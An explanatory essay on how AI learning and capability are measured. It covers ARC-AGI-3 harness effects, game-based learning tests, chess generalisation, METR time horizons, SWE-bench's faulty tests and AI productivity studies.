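ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. They designed the private ones to be harder and different in kind.

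The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful first-time player takes *h* actions to finish a level and the model takes *a*, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

*VISTA* (2026) uses this version of the scoring rule, which follows the official scoring program. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

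Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 1)/15, or about 47%. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would earn at most 4% of its credit. But the levels come in order, so a model stopped on an early level also loses its chance at the later ones.

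When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Gemini 3.1 Pro the best score, 0.37%. ARC Prize then revised its figures, and in the April version of its paper Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%.

ARC Prize contrasts these scores with the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the designers considered it only if at least two finished every level, so the statement does not mean that a typical person solves them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in making the human figure look low, but one would expect an average well below 100% because failed levels count as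 zero.

The launch scores also made models look worse at learning rules than they are. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, averaging 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The text versions did not match the originals exactly, since some of the original puzzles are spatial. Still, a model that scored 0.4% on the official test could evidently work out unfamiliar rules when it didn't have to infer them from a 4,096-cell grid.

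### Two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 private games. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and determines what information the model receives and retains.

In July, OpenAI had investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 7.8%. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had a record of its moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping the oldest part of the record, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. With these changes, Sol's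 score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI's models means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

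| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra's memory was kept, extra reasoning improved its score very little, and even the worst reasoning setting scored 96.7%. OpenAI's announcement says that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", as Fortune (2026) noted, but choosing the best setting therefore made little difference here. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

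Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The improvement in the Standard harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

The Standard harness is fair for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to win under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people set the baseline, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could win the games, but in the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about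 half as many on average. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a benchmark of small games with fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance. ARC Prize agrees and calls the result a step change, but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Chollet had said in the spring that any rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. His statement is compatible with ARC Prize's position, and ARC Prize had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

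### Learning a board game

A typical attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took a person about seven minutes. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test learning over a much longer period. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part that Epoch AI uses. The model has to discover the game's 21 objectives. It plays ten or more times and can take notes, and only the last playthroughs count toward its score.

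In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. The game's main danger is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day in the game ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and lasts about 15 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round, lasted fewer than eight rounds, and didn't get better at avoiding fatigue.

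The models also experimented very little. Players choose their deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The models mostly kept choosing similar decks, even though they could use most of their playthroughs for practice. With a guide written by an experienced player, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

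Two months later Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*. It had found that one card let it bypass most of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without recognizing how powerful it was. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model discovers "one weird trick". Finding the trick was still an achievement, and the best of the 13 people who completed Epoch AI's human trial had used the same card.

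A model could also score high by playing well from the start. To measure learning separately, Epoch AI compares a model's result after eight practice playthroughs with its result when it has only two playthroughs, both of which count. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in July the gains from practice were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. The models had therefore begun to learn from practice, though five objectives out of 21 is a modest gain from eight playthroughs, which would take a person at least 16 hours.

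Memory settings also affect scores. When the software summarised the model's history more often, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, thought the note-taking set-up probably made models look worse at learning than they are.

### Pokémon and *Slay the Spire*

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops in a Pokémon game. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. It also reports that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not very far from what a ten-year-old would need.

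She also compared the computing involved. She estimated that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token. A second of the child's thinking then equals

$$\frac{10^{15}}{4\times10^{11}} = 2{,}500\ \text{tokens}$$

The child's brain would do as much computing in 50 hours as the model does to process 450 million tokens. Cotra concluded that Claude was significantly more efficient at learning the game.

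The comparison leaves out everything before the game began, including the model's training and the child's first ten years. Pokémon is among the most written-about games in the world, and the model has probably read guides to it. The brain's computing power is also known only roughly. The estimate makes it plausible that playing the game took the model less computing than it would take a child. It is much weaker evidence about learning an unfamiliar game, which is what Chollet's definition is about.

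*Slay the Spire 2*, a card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower, is a somewhat better test because it is new. According to OpenAI, it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ends. In August 2026, Cotra knew of a system using a harness built specially for the game that had won six of ten games at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. By October, Epoch AI reported win rates for the two *Slay the Spire* games of above 90% at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Some of this skill may come from knowledge of the original game, which is similar to the sequel and has plenty of advice about it online.

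### Chess in unfamiliar positions

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a problem is without changing the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave language models 1,500 positions and asked for the best move in each. A third of the positions were common in master games. Another third came from playing random legal moves from the start. For the last third, the researchers scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces a side over the board, producing positions that would almost never occur in a real game.

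These are the percentages of answers that were illegal moves:

| Model | Common positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Move quality also fell, but that is harder to interpret because strange positions may be harder to play. The illegal moves are easier to interpret, because a bishop moves the same way wherever it stands, and a player who knows the rules should be able to follow them in any position. The models seem to have relied partly on what usually happens in familiar positions.

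The comparison is imperfect because the player in a scattered position may already be in check, which makes most moves illegal, and because nobody tested people on the same positions. Claude's count also includes many answers that were not in valid chess notation (14.4% of its answers overall).

A bigger limitation is that the models in the table used as little reasoning as their settings allowed. When Pleiss and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at a moderate level, its average loss on scattered positions, including the penalty for illegal moves, fell by 65%. The loss was still about 25 times as high as on common positions, even though the model wrote five times as much. Reasoning greatly improved results on positions that the model had almost certainly never seen, so the evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' view that reasoning mainly helps models use what they already know.

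They did not test the leading models of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a benchmark of 100 new positions, each with a single best move. No leading model had reached 40% on it by December 2025, while two strong human players got 75% on a sample. The positions come from games that began with six random moves by each side, so they are unusual but much closer to ordinary chess than positions with scattered pieces.

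### Learning or practice?

Hidden games stop a model from memorising solutions, but a company could still train it on thousands of similar generated games in which the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper counts this as a form of overfitting, meaning preparation too narrow to help elsewhere, and says the official results should discount it as far as possible. Outsiders cannot tell from the score alone whether a company trained its model this way.

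The paper also gives an example of narrow preparation. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another that the researchers had not prepared for. Astra, by contrast, averaged 99.9% over 55 games, so it cannot have failed any of them, and the designers made those games unlike the public ones.

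Astra's score fell by more than a third when it lost its earlier thoughts, which is also evidence that it was learning during play. The drop should have been small if it had already learned the games beforehand. Some of the drop may have come from forgetting where things were or what it had planned, rather than the rules. But its notes recorded rules and the effects of controls as well as positions, so it was at least writing down things it had found out in the game.

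Practice on similar games may still have taught the model how to explore one. Under Chollet's definition, that practice would count against the model, but human testers also have years of experience with games and screens. The fairest way to separate earlier practice from learning during play would be to measure improvement within a new kind of game, as Epoch AI does by comparing ten playthroughs with two. On that measure, the best models of October 2026 do learn, but their learning is much less impressive than their ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

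## Software tasks measured by human working time

Much paid work takes a person days or weeks, far longer than the minutes or hours it takes to learn a new game. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Gains on real software projects have been much smaller, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model could take over a day and a half of a programmer's work.

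### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

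METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed or tried.

The model then attempts each task about eight times, using tools to run commands and edit files, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

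$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the curve crosses 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% at only 27 minutes. Those two points determine the slope:

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)}\approx 0.58$$

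The formula then gives a success rate for any length of task:

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model can fail some tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model works on its own, and models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

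### The trend and the top of the scale

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks and recalculated the trend:

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

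The first row barely changes, partly because METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023. The other rows show faster progress on the new suite, where the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than before and the estimate for GPT-5 was 55% higher. Growth since 2024 appears to have been faster on both suites, but how much faster depends considerably on the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, counts only 14 tasks in the original suite that take between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025.

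In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In an analysis of the method published that month, METR (2026) found that better results on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes reduced its horizon from 12 hours to nine. The formula assumes that a strong model almost never fails an easy task, so a few such failures flatten the curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks.

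The largest problem is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. The other lengths are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than four. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though the analyst was very unsure of the size of the effect.

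A few tasks can also change the measured horizon considerably. Without the 15% of tasks that METR has made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, though Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The model may just be good at making programs run faster, which several of the public tasks require.

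In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data show roughly at what task lengths its success rate is high, but not at what length it falls to half. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 is above the 16-hour limit.

The 80% horizon is even less certain. Most of the alternative methods in METR's analysis give a higher figure than the published one, in some cases twice as high. But *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, argues that the published figures are about ten times too high, because they apply to a task of typical difficulty for its length, and harder tasks lower the success rate.

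### Does length measure depth?

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many separate pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals another bug that can be understood only in light of the earlier ones. A time horizon is therefore closest to a measure of depth in the sense of how many steps depend on earlier steps.

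The number of steps explains only part of the results. If a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work and succeeded at half of all tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, it would succeed at 80% of 93-minute tasks and 32% of eight-hour tasks. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 instead shows 80% success at 27 minutes and 43% at eight hours. The model failed more of the short tasks and passed more of the long ones than it would have with a constant error rate. Errors in the human times could account for some of this difference, because they also flatten the curve. The rest suggests that some short tasks are hard for reasons other than length.

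*The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), a post on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog, similarly objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty. One METR task is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any of them twice. It takes a person 23 hours 37 minutes, and its instructions run to 3,000 words with many special cases. The person probably spends much of that time getting details right. A person might also spend hours on the domino puzzle and then write the solution in two lines. Both are long tasks when measured by human time, although only the puzzle depends on a new idea.

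Multiplying the human working time of a task by a given factor does not always make it harder for a machine by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' horizons passed through most of this easier range between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and o1, at about 40. This may account for some of the rapid growth in 2024, and growth in the horizon since then may understate how much models have improved. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader point that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so a claim that ability itself is growing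 exponentially has no clear meaning.

METR has a newer measure that comes closer to testing for new ideas. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models try to improve the program further, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though that estimate is very uncertain, and most of their time goes on ideas that fail. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could be used in principle, but many weren't very original.

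Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only two of 32 failures by o1 were of this kind, while half came from giving up too early. Newman had expected in 2023 that models would do badly at noticing a problem and going back, but this evidence suggests they improved a good deal within about a year.

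### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can mark the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes them so unlike real work that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences. For instance, the tasks involve no other people or AI systems, and few have heavy penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

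Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or surroundings that change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is reasonable evidence that the trend is not confined to the tidiest problems. It is only weak evidence about the messiest work, because every task in the suite had to be one that a computer could mark.

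Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), applied the method to other benchmarks. In a later note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reported that the follow-up had found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. One reason is that the models are poor at interpreting images.

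The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. When METR tried the method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times. At that ratio, a five-hour task might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace five hours of an experienced employee's work.

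*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, extends METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

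### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

In SWE-bench, a model gets the code of a real open-source Python project and a user's report of a problem, such as a chart with the wrong labels. The model has to change the code to fix the problem, and it passes if the changed code passes tests that the model has not seen. When the benchmark appeared in 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. OpenAI later had people select 500 problems that seemed clear and fair, which became SWE-bench Verified. The best score on these was 80.9% by late 2025.

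Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's estimates of human working time were partly responsible. The estimates assumed an engineer who already knew the code, so they were too short for the easiest problems and made older models look too weak.

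In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes the audit behind this conclusion. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

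Faulty tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. If 59.4% of the 138 problems are faulty, that is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that always wrote correct code but had no information about what the faulty tests required would score about 84%. The best score was close to that by the end of 2025. Scores well above 84% are harder to interpret, because a model that had seen the original fix could reproduce the required name. But contamination probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 2%, because models also improved rapidly on METR's private tasks.

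Code that passes the tests may also not be ready for real use. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its code was ready to use. The code often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or had formatting and quality problems. METR later asked maintainers to review SWE-bench Verified solutions written by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed. The models had often fixed the fault, so their scores reflected some real ability, but the benchmark measured only part of what a maintainer needs from a programmer.

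### Faster coding, but few more releases

METR has also measured directly whether AI saves programmers time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

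This result is less contradictory than it looks, because the best models at the time had horizons of about an hour. Horizons are also measured against people who are new to a project, while the developers in the trial were experts on their own code. The trial was small, though, and those models are now old.

In a follow-up that METR started in August 2025, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. The results are likely to understate AI's benefit, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the people and tasks that AI helped most. AI assistance had probably become more useful since the first trial, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

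Larger studies in 2026 by He and colleagues and by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity had risen far more than software releases. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Downloads are a harsh test because users have limited time for new software, however good it is. The smaller increase in releases is more informative because developers can publish a release whether or not anyone wants it.

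One explanation is that the tests leave out the hard part of the job. Besides writing code, somebody has to decide what to build, check the code, make it fit with the rest of the system and take responsibility when it fails. If AI speeds up only the writing, these other stages limit how much time it saves. For example, if writing takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it three times as fast, the project takes 73% as long as before, so the team can complete about 36% more projects.

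The other explanation is that organisations adapt slowly. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026), a newsletter post about the Mythos result, argues that a new record will not by itself persuade companies to hand over the work. On this view, the gap should shrink as companies change their procedures, even if the models stay the same. Some of the caution is reasonable. METR points out in its note that certain tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Taken literally, the curve for Opus 4.5 implies that it would reach that rate only on tasks that take people about 20 seconds or less. METR has too little data to support a figure so far from the middle of the curve, but its data do not support handing over hour-long tasks unchecked either.

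AI companies are a useful comparison because they have strong reasons to adopt their own products quickly. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of the internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. At Anthropic, employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate may be too high because it comes from tasks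 that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report.

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for a gap inside these companies. It also cannot explain why maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests, or why METR's staff found no use for the models' evaluations, because in those cases experts judged the work itself. The missing parts of the job probably account for much of the gap, at least in software. Slow adoption may also matter in ordinary companies, but its effect cannot be measured from the figures for activity and releases, because a team that had not yet learned to review AI-written code quickly would produce the same pattern as a team whose AI-written code was not worth releasing.

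## Rating benchmark questions by the abilities they demand

A problem can take a person an hour because it needs a long calculation, specialist knowledge or a new idea. METR's time horizon treats all of these problems as equally difficult. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these sources of difficulty by rating each question on 18 scales, without using any model's results. They found that several benchmarks test something other than their names suggest. Their ratings also predict, moderately well, which unfamiliar questions a model will get right. *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

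### The scales

Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover other things that make a question harder. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests, so a low rating suggests possible contamination. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need, much like METR's measure. Putting ten easy sums into one question raises its volume but not its demand for quantitative reasoning.

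Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A rubric describes each level and gives three example questions for it. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question one level higher, so about one person in a thousand could answer a level 4 question.

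In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues list a question about a 58-year-old man at level 5 for knowledge of applied sciences (which include medicine), level 3 for logical reasoning and level 2 for quantitative reasoning. Most people would lack the knowledge to answer it, but a model trained on the relevant textbooks might have more trouble with the reasoning.

### Rating 16,108 questions

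GPT-4o rated the questions, which came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each scale, it read the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step and chose a level, producing 289,944 ratings in total. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce the same number of ratings.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three raters per question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and otherwise took the majority rating. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is generally considered good, GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86. The raters' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. All five had co-written the paper, however, so they probably understood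 the rubrics better than outsiders would have.

### From ratings to abilities

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models, ranging from OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which got 10% right, to o1, which got 84%. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They find this level by fitting a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. METR calculates time horizons in the same way, but uses the length of the task instead of the level of demand.

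A model that fails a medical calculation may be good at arithmetic but know too little medicine. The researchers therefore use a question to measure an ability only if the question isn't rated higher on any other ability's scale. The question about the 58-year-old man is used to measure applied-science knowledge but not logical reasoning.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It correctly answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate. If the researchers added 500 copies of every level 5 question, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because it would get the same share right at each level. An ability is therefore more stable than a score, which depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

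Ability estimates above 5 are less certain because few good questions are rated 5 and no question is rated higher. To extend the curve beyond their data, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit. The assumption matters most for the strongest models, whose success falls only slightly within the range tested.

### What the benchmarks demand

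LogiQA, a set of civil service exam questions, is meant to measure logical reasoning. But its questions also demand considerable ability on nearly every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model could therefore improve its score by learning more facts or reading more carefully, without getting better at logic. The reasoning questions in the LiveBench benchmark have a similar problem.

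Other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason all test reasoning about time, but their questions vary little in how much of this reasoning they require. TimeQA and TimeDial also have low ratings on every scale, as do mathematics questions from the GRE and GMAT, two admission exams for graduate study. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, covers a wide range of demands, but its overall score mixes them.

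These are only 20 benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, systematically reviews 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. It examines how well benchmark makers establish construct validity, whereas Zhou and colleagues examine the questions themselves. Bean and colleagues warn that an unnoticed mismatch between a task and the ability it is meant to measure can misdirect research and policy, and provide a checklist for designers.

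### How reasoning models differ

Zhou and colleagues tested o1, o1-mini and four smaller models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These six models were clearly better than the others at logical and quantitative reasoning, at picking out relevant information and at working out what other people think. Some of these gains appeared even in a model with 7 billion parameters. Knowledge depended mainly on model size, and the small reasoning models had much less of it.

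This supports the real-ability explanation, because the reasoning models were better mainly at the kinds of thinking that a chain of thought should help with. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, since the models were also trained on different text. The result about other people's minds is the least certain because it comes from only about 300 questions.

### Predicting success on new questions

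In a simplified example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

To make the predictions, the researchers trained a separate random forest, a type of statistical program, for each model. Each forest used a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compared the forests with two programs that used the question's text. One was based on numerical representations of the words, and the other was a small Llama model trained to make the same predictions. They also tested all three methods on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data.

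The table shows how often each program predicts a higher chance of success for a question the model gets right than for one the model gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Questions | Demand ratings | Word representations | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

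Averaged over all 15 models, the ratings have their largest advantage on new benchmarks. For o1, the strongest model, the two methods nearly tied on new benchmarks, with the ratings scoring 0.710 and the trained Llama 0.704. But the ratings' probabilities for o1 were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 9.5 for the trained Llama's.

A random forest can find patterns that have little to do with ability, such as a combination of ratings typical of one benchmark. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried a fixed formula that compares the model's ability with the question's demand on each scale and allows for guessing. It scored 0.76, which suggests that comparing abilities with demands accounts for much of the predictive accuracy. This score is slightly inflated because the researchers had estimated the abilities from the same questions.

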